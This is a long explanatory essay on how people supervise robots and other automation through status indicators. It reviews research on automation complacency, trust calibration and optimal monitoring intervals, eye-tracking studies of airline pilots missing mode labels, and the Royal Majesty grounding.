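# Do status indicators help people supervise robots? Automation complacency, operator trust and the design of displays

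## What a status indicator does for a person supervising a robot

In supervisory control, a machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Pilots flying on autopilot, power station operators and staff who look after delivery robots all work this way for at least part of the day. *Human–Robot Interaction* (Sheridan, 2016) traces the gradual development of robots from mechanical arms for handling nuclear waste, which a person controlled continuously, to machines that do many kinds of work under human supervision. A person who no longer steers the machine needs another way to know its condition, and designers usually provide a status indicator, which is any signal that shows a person the state of an automated system.

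Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long asked whether status indicators keep supervisors watching or lead them to stop. The question remains open partly because "watching", "trust" and "helps" each have several meanings.

### A warehouse robot and its lamp

A warehouse worker who packs orders might also supervise a mobile robot that carries shelves from the storage aisles to the packing area. The robot plans its own routes and steers around people and pallets. The worker has to notice when something goes wrong and fix it, either by pausing the robot from a screen at her bench or by walking over to it. She has to do this while packing orders, and she can rarely see the robot's whole route.

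Some commercial robots use coloured lights to show their status. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (2021) describes LED bands on all four sides of the robot, which show its current status by colour and moving patterns, and separate signal lights that blink for turns. The colour code in Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Quick Start* (2022) includes purple and yellow for a general error, blue for manual driving and a wavering white for a robot that is waiting for a person's response. Universal Robots' *Light Ring* documents a ring of light on a robot arm, where steady green means that the arm is running automatically and slowly flashing green means that it is running at reduced parameters. Someone who only glances at the ring may miss the difference. The user can also change the colours or switch the ring off, so green may mean different things at different sites.

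A lamp reduces everything the robot might be doing to a few states. The worker's screen adds other kinds of indicator. A mode label ("automatic", "manual", "paused") shows which set of rules governs the robot, but not how well it is doing. A gauge, such as one for battery charge, shows a level, so she can see a decline before it reaches a limit. A confidence reading is the robot's estimate of how likely it is to be right, for instance about its position on the map, and that estimate can be wrong. An alert is a message or sound meant to interrupt her.

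Designers also have to choose what the indicator does when nothing is wrong. A continuous display, such as a green lamp, stays lit through the shift and changes when the robot's state changes. An exception-based indicator, such as a red lamp, stays dark until there is a fault. If the red lamp's bulb fails, a faulty robot looks the same as a healthy one, whereas anyone who looks at a failed green lamp can see that it is out. The drawback of the green lamp is that it shows the same thing nearly all the time.

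Either lamp can show only what the robot's sensors and software have detected. Suppose the robot has mistaken one aisle for an identical aisle next to it. Its sensor readings fit the map well, so the lamp is green and the confidence reading is high. But the camera view on the worker's screen shows the wrong shelf numbers. That view is raw data, which she can check independently of the indicator. For supervision to work well, the indicator has to match the robot's real state, and she has to turn her attention to it, notice what it shows, form a correct belief, decide whether to check further, and act in time. Supervision can fail at any of the later steps even when the lamp works as designed.

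### Two expectations

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial process control, is the classic account of the supervisor's predicament. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, chiefly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. The operator has to check the work of a system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm must therefore detect the faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. She thought that showing target values could help operators monitor a process, but also that they would not watch the screen if a failure was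 very unlikely.

That argument contains both of the expectations people have of status indicators. The hopeful one is that a visible state keeps the supervisor informed and ready. Between orders, the worker glances up, sees whether the robot is moving, waiting or stopped, and so keeps a rough idea of what it is doing. Bainbridge gives a reason to value this knowledge. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. Someone who has to step in suddenly without that feel acts on minimal information. A well-made display might help the supervisor keep some of it throughout the shift.

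On the pessimistic view, a worker will either stop noticing the indicator or rely on it instead of looking at the robot. These are different failures, though people tend to conflate them. In the first, she doesn't take in the indicator even when her eyes pass over it. Bainbridge remarked that making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In the second, she reads the indicator correctly, sees green, and therefore doesn't open the camera view. Making the indicator brighter might fix the first problem but worsen the second.

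A status lamp can help or harm supervision, depending on the fault. When the robot has stopped and is waiting for a response, a white light visible across the floor will probably bring the supervisor to it sooner. When the robot is in the wrong aisle but its lamp is green, the lamp does harm if it leads the supervisor to skip a camera check that would have revealed the mistake.

### Complacency, bias and two ways of responding

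Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, and so missing failures or finding them late. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, identified the features that most definitions share. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) restates them: a person is monitoring an automated system, does so less often than some norm or optimum, and performance suffers as a result. Suppose the warehouse requires a camera check every ten minutes. If the worker has not opened the camera view for an hour, and has therefore missed that the robot has been standing across a fire door for the last forty minutes, all three features are present.

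If the robot had run faultlessly during that hour, she would have behaved the same way and nothing would have suffered. Under the three-part definition she would not have been complacent, which seems odd. Merritt and colleagues note a related complaint, that researchers who infer complacency only when an error has occurred define it partly by the outcome it is supposed to explain. Researchers could instead compare how often a person looks with how often she ought to look.

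That requires a standard, and a small calculation with invented figures shows what one might depend on. Let each look at the camera cost the worker five seconds of packing. Let the robot get stuck once in forty hours (144,000 seconds) on average, and let every second that it stays stuck cost three seconds of other people's work. If she looks every *T* seconds, a stuck robot waits *T*/2 seconds for her on average, and the cost per second of running is

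5/*T* + (3/144,000) × (*T*/2).

This is lowest when *T* is about 690 seconds, or eleven and a half minutes. With a robot ten times as reliable, the best interval grows to a little over 36 minutes, so looking less often at a more reliable machine is not in itself a lapse. The psychologist Neville Moray made this point about monitoring in general. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites it as a rival explanation for what looks like excessive trust, since operators may be weighing the time and effort of looking against the probability of a failure. If a stuck robot can block an escape route or injure somebody, each second of delay can do so much harm that no practical rate of glancing is enough, and the site needs some other safeguard.

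Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. For example, the worker does nothing about the robot across the fire door because no alert has appeared. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on a wrong cue. For example, she closes aisle seven after an alert about an obstacle there, although the camera view shows an empty floor. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They also found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they ordinarily do for the packing worker.

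Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is responding when an indicator signals a problem, as when a worker walks over because an alert sounds. Reliance is assuming that all is well when it signals none, as when the worker goes on packing because the alert is silent. The distinction came out of an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people made less than optimal use of a warning system's information whether or not it was valid. Meyer developed the distinction later in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In Lee and See's account of the 2001 experiment, people were more cautious with a signal that marked something abnormal than with one that confirmed normal operation. Although it comes from a single experiment, this finding bears directly on the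 choice between a red lamp and a green one.

The two responses need not rise and fall together. A worker may shrug off half the alerts she hears and still take silence as proof that the robot is fine. (Many writers, Lee and See among them, use "reliance" more broadly, for leaving a task to the automation at all. Meyer's narrower sense is the more useful one for indicators.)

### Trust and calibration

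Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. The packing worker may thoroughly distrust the robot and still not check on it because twenty orders are waiting.

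Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability. If the robot completes 95 trips in 100 without help, a worker who expects 99 overtrusts it and will check too little. One who expects 70 distrusts it, and will spend a good part of her shift walking over to a robot that is working. (Trust is more than a predicted success rate, but the rate is the easiest part to compare with the facts.)

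A worker can be right about a robot's average reliability and still trust it too much in some places. Suppose the robot completes 99 trips in 100 in the wide aisles, where it makes most of its journeys, but only 80 in 100 near the loading dock. A worker who expects 95 everywhere is about right on average, but she trusts the robot too much at the dock, where her attention would be most useful. Lee and See use the term specificity for trust that follows such differences, whether between parts of a system or from one situation or moment to another. A lamp that is the same green in both places doesn't help her adjust her trust, but an indicator that changed as the robot approached the dock might.

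Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and two of the findings they review explain why. People may monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In research on displays that cue a person to possible targets, more realistic imagery also raised both trust and use of the cues. An attractive screen could therefore raise a worker's trust in a robot without any improvement in the robot itself.

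### What counts as better supervision

After a month with the new lamp, the warehouse manager wants to know whether it has helped. He could measure routine performance by counting orders packed and trips completed. He could count the failures that the worker caught and time how long she took, or record how often she looked at the robot, the lamp and the camera view. He could also ask her how far she trusts the robot and how heavy her workload feels. These measures can easily disagree. If the lamp saves her the walk across the floor, she packs more orders and feels less burdened, and she may well report more trust. But without that walk, she may also miss more of the faults that the lamp does not cover. Those faults are also the hardest to count, because a robot that gets stuck once in forty hours fails about four times in a month of day shifts, which is too few to show a difference.

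People's attitudes towards automation are a poor guide to how well they will detect its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that used a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7%. Merritt and colleagues later tested a new questionnaire online with 475 people. Attitudes towards monitoring were moderately related to how often respondents said they would check an automated system in imagined situations (a correlation of magnitude 0.42), but attitudes towards using automation to lighten one's workload showed no significant relation. The study relied entirely on self-reports, and no respondent monitored a machine.

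How often operators look at a display is not always a good measure of how well they supervise. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. An observer who scored them on how diligently they checked would have rated them highly.

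## How supervisors divide their attention, and when monitoring lapses

Few supervisors have nothing to do but watch a machine. Those who do may watch it well, and the best-known experiment on automation complacency shows how much difference other work makes. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand, managed the fuel and watched the engine gauges. A computer routine also monitored the gauges and dealt with most of the malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

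The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, gives the high level as 87.5% and the low level as 56.25%, so the routine missed two of every sixteen malfunctions at the high level and seven at the low level. Parasuraman and Manzey put the detection rates at 82% for people with the switching routine and 33% for people with the constant one. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

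When participants had only the gauges to watch, without steering or fuel management, they detected nearly every failure, however reliable the routine was. Participants with all three tasks had the same gauges, so they missed failures because they had other things to attend to, not because the gauges were hard to read.

In Prinzel's account of the experiment, people did equally badly with a constantly good routine and a constantly poor one, and the researchers concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. This is surprising, because people who spent two hours with a routine that missed seven malfunctions in sixteen had ample opportunity to learn that it needed watching. Merritt and colleagues give a less detailed summary, in which complacency was greatest when reliability was both high and constant.

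One explanation is what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment", an impression that a person accepts without thought and then doesn't reconsider. A participant might decide in the first few minutes that the routine handles the gauges. A routine that keeps changing makes such an impression harder to form. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The level of reliability probably matters too. In another experiment that Merritt and colleagues cite, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who did the whole job by hand.

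Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison in 1997, with constant reliability of 87.5% for half the participants and alternating reliability for the other half. Constant reliability again led to poor detection, even with the gauges in the centre of the screen.

An older experiment found no such lapse. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), as Prinzel describes their work, gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. Participants responded slowly to the early failure but faster to the late one. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to the short session and to participants having only one thing to monitor. The session length is a weak explanation, since Parasuraman's own participants lapsed within 20 minutes. The single task is a better explanation, and it fits what happened when Parasuraman and colleagues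 removed the steering and fuel tasks.

### When failures are rare

Automation in service usually misses far fewer than one engine malfunction in eight, and a supervisor may go for weeks without seeing a failure. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used the same three tasks but had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People were worse at detecting that failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine without automation. More of them caught the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of the session than in the last ten.

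People who watched only the gauges did equally well early and late. But another group, who watched a very simple visual display and had no other work, also got worse with time. Tedium can therefore cause lapses even without competing work. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible even in theory. Their paper is a commentary rather than an experiment, but even without accepting its whole argument, one can doubt a procedure that relies on a person staring at a steady lamp.

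In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants wait across three sessions for a single failure. In their two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They also did worse on displays that took more thought to monitor, and their monitoring declined as they gained experience with the system. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded from their review that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

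In a study with a single failure, each participant can catch or miss only one event. The result shows how people respond to a failure after a long period of normal operation, but not how well they would monitor the machine the next day, after seeing it fail.

### Where supervisors look

A supervisor who misses a failure may never have looked, or may have looked without taking in what she saw. Recording eye movements can help researchers distinguish the two. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, in which pilots would share decisions about their routes with controllers. An automated aid warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers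 detected a particular conflict better without it than with it.

Merritt and colleagues report that the controllers who missed the automation's error had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than the controllers who caught it, which may explain why they missed it. They cite two other eye-tracking studies with similar results, and conclude that complacency is mainly a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. These controllers were experienced professionals, so inexperience cannot explain the shift.

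Operators who seldom check a display are not necessarily careless. In *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom Systems*, John Senders (1964) had people watch several dials whose pointers moved at different speeds. They looked more often at the pointers that moved faster. According to sampling theory, an observer can follow a signal whose fastest component repeats *W* times a second only by sampling it at least 2*W* times a second. A pointer whose fastest swing takes ten seconds therefore needs a look every five seconds, and one whose fastest swing takes ten minutes needs a look every five minutes. Senders's observers roughly followed this pattern, although they looked at the slow dials somewhat more often than the theory requires and at the fast dials somewhat less.

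A green lamp that changes once in forty hours earns almost no looks under this rule. The rule concerns only how to keep track of a signal, however, and leaves out how much it matters to miss a change. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2003), in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, worked with a fuller model called SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its additive form, the tendency to look at a given place is

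*s*S − *ef*EF + *ex*EX + *v*V.

The lowercase letters are weights. Salience (S) is how strongly the place draws the eye, and effort (EF) is how hard it is to look there, whether that means moving the eyes, turning the head or opening a window on a screen. Expectancy (EX) is how often the viewer expects to find something new, which is Senders's finding in another form. Value (V) is how much the information matters to the viewer's tasks. An ideal observer would use only expectancy and value, but the model includes salience and effort because real people look at bright things and avoid places that are awkward to look at.

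For the packing worker, the order screen has high expectancy and high value, since it changes every minute and she can't pack without it. The robot's camera view also has high value, because it could show a blocked fire door, but it takes some clicks to open and has shown nothing unusual for weeks. A designer can reduce the effort by leaving the camera view open in a corner of the screen. Expectancy is harder to change, because it comes from the robot's record. The alternating routine in the 1993 experiment may have worked by keeping expectancy high, because once every twenty minutes it had a period with many failures.

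### Trust and watching

Trust does not appear in the SEEV formula, but it could act through expectancy, since a supervisor who trusts a robot expects little new information from it. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, trust rose and monitoring fell as the automation became more reliable. Reliability could have caused both changes separately, because a person who meets fewer failures has more reason to trust the machine and less to gain from watching it. To find out whether trust itself reduces monitoring, researchers would have to compare people who trust the same machine to different degrees.

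Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, looked at such differences in a related behaviour, the decision to use automation at all. Seventeen military aviators completed four trials on a multitasking simulation, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable available for each of its four subtasks. They also filled in questionnaires about their general inclination to trust technology and their trust in this system. Neither score predicted how they used the automation. They handed over the busier subtasks, such as steering and managing resources, more often, and they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high.

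The study recorded whether aviators switched the automation on, not whether they monitored it afterwards, and a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest effect. Still, it adds to the doubts that the surveys of complacency had already raised about questionnaires. A site that wants to know whether its staff watch a robot would do better to record when they open the camera view than to ask how much they trust it.

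Self-confidence may matter too. Prinzel studied people's belief in their ability to monitor and called it a "double-edged" sword. It reduced the potential for complacency, but it also limited how people used automation to manage their workload, so a confident monitor may insist on doing too much herself. It increased other hazardous states of awareness as well, a term researchers use for conditions such as daydreaming from boredom or fixating on one thing.

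### How often is often enough?

The calculation for the warehouse robot has a general form. Let each look cost *k*, let failures occur at random at a rate of *r* per minute, and let each minute that a failure goes undetected cost *c*. If the supervisor looks every *T* minutes, the cost of looking and the cost of undetected failures add up, per minute, to

*k*/*T* + *rcT*/2.

A longer interval saves on looking and adds to the damage. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

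*T* = √(2*k*/(*rc*)).

In this example, the loss from one look is the unit, so *k* = 1. The robot fails once in 6,000 minutes (100 hours) of running, and each minute that a failure goes undetected causes as much loss as 60 looks. The interval between looks is then *T* = √200, or about 14 minutes. A supervisor who keeps exactly to this interval will still take seven minutes on average to find a failure. If a failure does all its damage within one minute, she will find only about one in fourteen before the damage is complete.

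Because the formula uses a square root, a robot that fails a hundredth as often should still get a tenth as many looks. A supervisor who cut her looks in proportion to the failures would cut them far too much. The total cost also changes slowly around the best interval. If the supervisor in the example looks every 28 minutes instead of every 14, the total cost rises by only 25%, although failures go unnoticed for twice as long on average. She would need to see a great many failures before she could tell from experience that she was looking too seldom.

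In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) used Moray's point about rational looking to object to the complacency experiments, arguing that even an observer who samples optimally will miss some failures. The example supports them, because a study that counted only detections would class the 14-minute supervisor as complacent even though no other interval would have cost less.

The objection works less well against the 1993 experiment. The constantly poor routine failed three and a half times as often as the constantly good one, so by the formula people should have looked at it nearly twice as often, but they detected its failures no better. It also produced about one and a half times as many failures as the routine that switched between the two levels. People working with it therefore had more reason to look, yet they caught a much smaller share of the failures. If the participants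 were weighing the effort of checking against failure rates, they were doing it badly. They may not have had time to learn the rates, or may have cared more about steering than about the gauges, but neither possibility explains why switching helped so much.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) tested for complacency with a model of the best way to sample in a flight simulation with one automated task. Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model's cost function to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as one would expect if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson argued was inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for their poor performance. This improvement is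 evidence against the idea that experience with a reliable machine steadily wears down attention, but it doesn't show that the participants monitored well, because they may have started very poorly.

In the same model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. That seems to conflict with a formula in which the failure rate plays a large part. One simple way to get such a result is for each fault to be visible only briefly. Suppose a gauge leaves its normal range for *w* minutes and then returns, and each missed event costs a fixed sum *C*. A look every *w* minutes catches every event, so more frequent looks would only add cost. If the supervisor looks less often than that, she catches a share *w*/*T* and the cost per minute becomes

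*k*/*T* + *rC*(1 − *w*/*T*).

As long as *rCw* is greater than *k*, this cost rises as the interval grows beyond *w*. The best interval is then *w*, however reliable the machine is, until failures become so rare that looking isn't worthwhile. If a fault lasts ten seconds, a look takes one second and a miss loses 600 seconds, that point comes when failures are more than 100 minutes apart. So whether a supervisor may reasonably relax with a reliable machine depends partly on whether its faults last until she next looks. A stuck robot will still be there to find, but a robot that briefly enters a forbidden aisle leaves nothing to see afterwards.

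According to Merritt and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey accept part of the objection, allowing that favouring the manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is highly reliable. But they point out that the shift of attention can still delay or prevent the discovery of the automation's errors. The arrangement can therefore be unsafe even when the supervisor behaves reasonably. A worker who checks every 14 minutes may be doing her job as well as anyone could, and a robot can still block a fire door for 14 minutes. Telling her to be more careful would be the wrong remedy. The warehouse could make checking easier, make a stuck robot less harmful, or add an indicator that catches the fault sooner, though with an indicator it would also make sense for her to check less often.

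### Whether complacency explains anything

Some critics object to the concept of complacency itself. In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that complacency and several related terms are folk models, everyday notions that researchers have adopted without turning them into science. In their view, such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into measurable parts, no finding can refute them, and people stretch them to cover situations they were not devised for.

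The older definitions that Prinzel collects partly support the charge about labels. Wiener (1981) defined complacency as a psychological state marked by "a low index of suspicion", and a manual for coding aviation safety reports defined it as a kind of self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance. Both definitions only give a synonym for complacency. Prinzel acknowledged that there was little consensus about what complacency is or how best to measure it.

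Accident reports illustrate the critics' objection. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. The flaps and slats on its wings have to be extended for take-off, but the crew had not extended them. They had missed the taxi checklist, which would have made them confirm the setting, and the take-off warning system failed, so no alarm sounded. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to the crew's "complacent reliance" on the aircraft's automation. Investigators could establish that the crew missed the checklist and that the warning system failed, but "complacent" adds a claim about the crew's state of mind, and the main evidence for it is the missed checklist. The claim doesn't explain why the crew missed the checklist that day, and it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against it.

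In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended these three concepts against critics. (Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around her and what will happen next.) Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure the concepts through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish them from how well people perform.

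That defence works for complacency only when researchers measure monitoring separately from failure detection. An experimenter can set a standard for how often participants should look and track their eyes. If people who looked often enough still missed the failure, that would count against complacency as the explanation. The 1993 experiment could also have counted against it, if constant and switching automation had produced the same detection rate. Accident investigators can seldom make such comparisons, because few machines record where their supervisor was looking.

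## Why an indicator in plain view can go unread

Even a complete record of where a supervisor looked would not show whether she took in what was there. The obvious remedy for a missed indicator is to move it to where people already look. Two experiments tried this with the flight simulation from the 1993 complacency study.

In the earlier work, the automated gauges were always to one side of the screen and the manual tasks were in the centre, so a participant who missed a failure might simply have been looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, put the gauges in the centre. Twelve people who were not pilots took part, and the routine that handled malfunctions stopped working completely for the last 20 minutes of their final session. Constant reliability still led to poor monitoring. Participants also showed no sign of trading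 performance on one task for performance on another, which is weak evidence against the idea that poor monitors put the saved effort into steering.

All twelve participants had the gauges in the centre, so the experiment can't show whether moving them there helped, only that it was not enough. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation*, laid the gauges over the steering task itself. Participants had to look at that part of the screen to steer, yet the complacency effect persisted.

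A third experiment, *The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation*, varied the distance between two related displays. Eleven qualified pilots monitored some systems by hand while the computer took over a targeting task. The targeting display then moved closer to the systems display, further from it or to a neutral position. The pilots did better when the computer handled the targeting, but moving the display closer did not bring the expected advantage.

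These studies are small, but together they make distance an unlikely cause of the misses. Superimposing the gauges brought the effort of looking, one of the factors in the SEEV model, close to zero. The 1993 study had already ruled out illegible gauges as the cause. That leaves the possibility that people looked at the gauges while attending to something else.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view because attention is on another task. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to follow part of the action in a video of a ball game, during which someone in a gorilla suit walked through the players. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that almost half the viewers could miss an event of this kind. They apply the idea to pilots, who may look at a setting and fail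 to see that it is wrong. The comparison is inexact because a pilot or a robot supervisor knows that watching the indicator is part of the job, while nobody had told the viewers to look for a gorilla.

One example from Mumaw and Billman is the crash of Spanair flight 5022, in which a visual check of the flaps did not reveal the wrong setting. After an accident, it is hard to rule out that the pilot went through the checklist without looking. Eye tracking in a simulator can show whether a pilot looked.

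### Airline pilots and their mode labels

An airliner's autopilot can hold an altitude, follow a programmed descent or keep to a target speed, and it behaves differently in each mode. Small labels on the pilot's main flight display, called flight mode annunciations, show which modes are active. They share the display with the airspeed and altitude readings, which pilots look at constantly.

In *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs*, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of 12 professional pilots on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. Sarter (2024) reports their results in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The modes changed 418 times over 12 flights. The pilots looked at the label within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never checked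 the remaining 40%. The rate of checking did not differ significantly between changes the pilots had made themselves and changes the automation made on its own.

The pilot flying the aircraft checked 56% of the changes and the other pilot checked 65%. If they checked independently, both would miss about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). The real figure is probably higher, because two people in one cockpit tend to be busy at the same moments.

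*Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) reveals more about what pilots take in, because the researchers planted errors for them to find. Mumaw described the design in a talk, *What's it doing now?* (2000), when the analysis was just beginning. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Sarter and her colleagues report that the pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode labels, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. Over an hour, 2.5% comes to 90 seconds, or more than 200 glances of that length, so these pilots did look at the labels, though briefly.

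Three times during the flight, the researchers made a label show the wrong mode for that phase. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it. In total, pilots looked at a wrong label at least 30 times and noticed the error only once.

The wrong labels had no effect on how the aircraft flew, and a pilot who relied on raw data, as these pilots mostly did, would have found the airspeed and altitude entirely normal. The label did matter in another event in the same flight, when a revision of the cruise altitude left the autopilot in a mode that would hold the aircraft level past the point where it should have started down. Until that point, the altitude reading was the same as it would have been in the correct mode, so a pilot had to read the label to foresee the problem. Mumaw and Billman report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of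 the other 16 had looked at the label, which showed the wrong mode, and done nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised.

The nine pilots may not have registered which mode the label named, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what that mode would do. A more conspicuous label might help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for training or a label with a plainer meaning. The researchers tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes after the flight and concluded that gaps in understanding had contributed, along with displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see.

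Some evidence also suggests that people look at indicators without fully taking them in. Diez and colleagues (2001), whose work Sarter reviews, had five Boeing 777 pilots fly two simulated flights and interrupted them six times to ask what their instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and engine power well. They could report that some automation mode was on, but not which one. They had tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the readings they later recalled correctly. With only five pilots, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the short glances in the 2007 study.

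Expectations may explain how people can look at an indicator without taking in what it shows. In a 2020 report on pilot monitoring, NASA researchers argue that pilots usually have some idea of what a reading will be before they look, and are surprised when it is very different. But this requires a specific expectation. A pilot who expects an altitude near 35,000 feet will be surprised to see 31,000, while one who expects only that some mode will be on won't be surprised by the wrong mode. The same may be true of a packing worker who glances at a robot's lamp just to see that it is lit.

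In some situations, pilots do check the mode labels often. Dill and Young (2015) recorded ten airline crews in a NASA simulator on approaches with bad weather, failed equipment and other complications. In Sarter's summary, the pilots who were flying looked at the labels every 9.5 seconds on average, and those who were monitoring looked every 4.1 seconds. Pilots know that the labels matter during an approach, so the model's expectancy and value terms would both be high. The results show that people can keep checking a small label for a while if they have reason to think it is about to matter. They seldom have such a reason to check a status lamp in the middle of an ordinary shift.

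### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. A warning label stayed on its position display for more than a day, and none of the officers acted on it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage, largely from the officers' testimony, in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

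The ship had two electronic systems for finding its position, a GPS receiver and Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land. At about 12:30 on 9 June, shortly after departure, the navigator compared them and found that they agreed to within about a mile. Soon afterwards the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. It kept showing a position because the shipping line had set it up to switch to dead reckoning, which works out a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. Wind and current can push a ship away from the estimated position, and the error grows with time.

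When this model of receiver switches to dead reckoning, it gives a one-second series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm. It then displays DR, for "dead reckoning", and SOL, for "solution", for as long as the condition continues. SOL means that the receiver cannot calculate its position from the satellites. The screen was 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide. The receiver could also set off a separate light or alarm, but nobody had connected one.

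The ship struck a shoal east of Nantucket Island at 22:25 on 10 June, nearly 34 hours after the navigator's comparison and about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the abbreviations during their watches. They also testified that they knew what the abbreviations meant and had seen them on other occasions. They took a position from the receiver every hour to plot on the chart, so between them they presumably read its figures about thirty times while the warning was on the same small screen. Bainbridge's remark about operators who write down numbers without noticing what they are fits this case closely.

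The testimony is weaker evidence than eye-tracking data would have been, because officers who have run a ship aground have an obvious reason to say they never saw the warning, rather than that they saw it and carried on.

Whatever they saw, the other equipment on the bridge gave them little reason to doubt the receiver. The autopilot steered by the receiver's position, so the ship appeared to stay on its programmed track. The radar screen showed a map of the intended route, drawn from the same data. When the master came to the bridge, he checked the plotted positions and the map, and both showed the ship on course because both relied on the receiver. The receiver had begun to mark its data as invalid in the electronic messages it sent out, but the autopilot kept using the data.

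The officers had independent evidence. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, because it appeared when and where the GPS had led him to expect the buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. Nantucket has radio towers with flashing red lights, but it is about 30 miles from the traffic lanes, and ships in the lanes generally can't see them. After 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report and did nothing further. He also told the master that he had seen the next buoy, though he had not. He later testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

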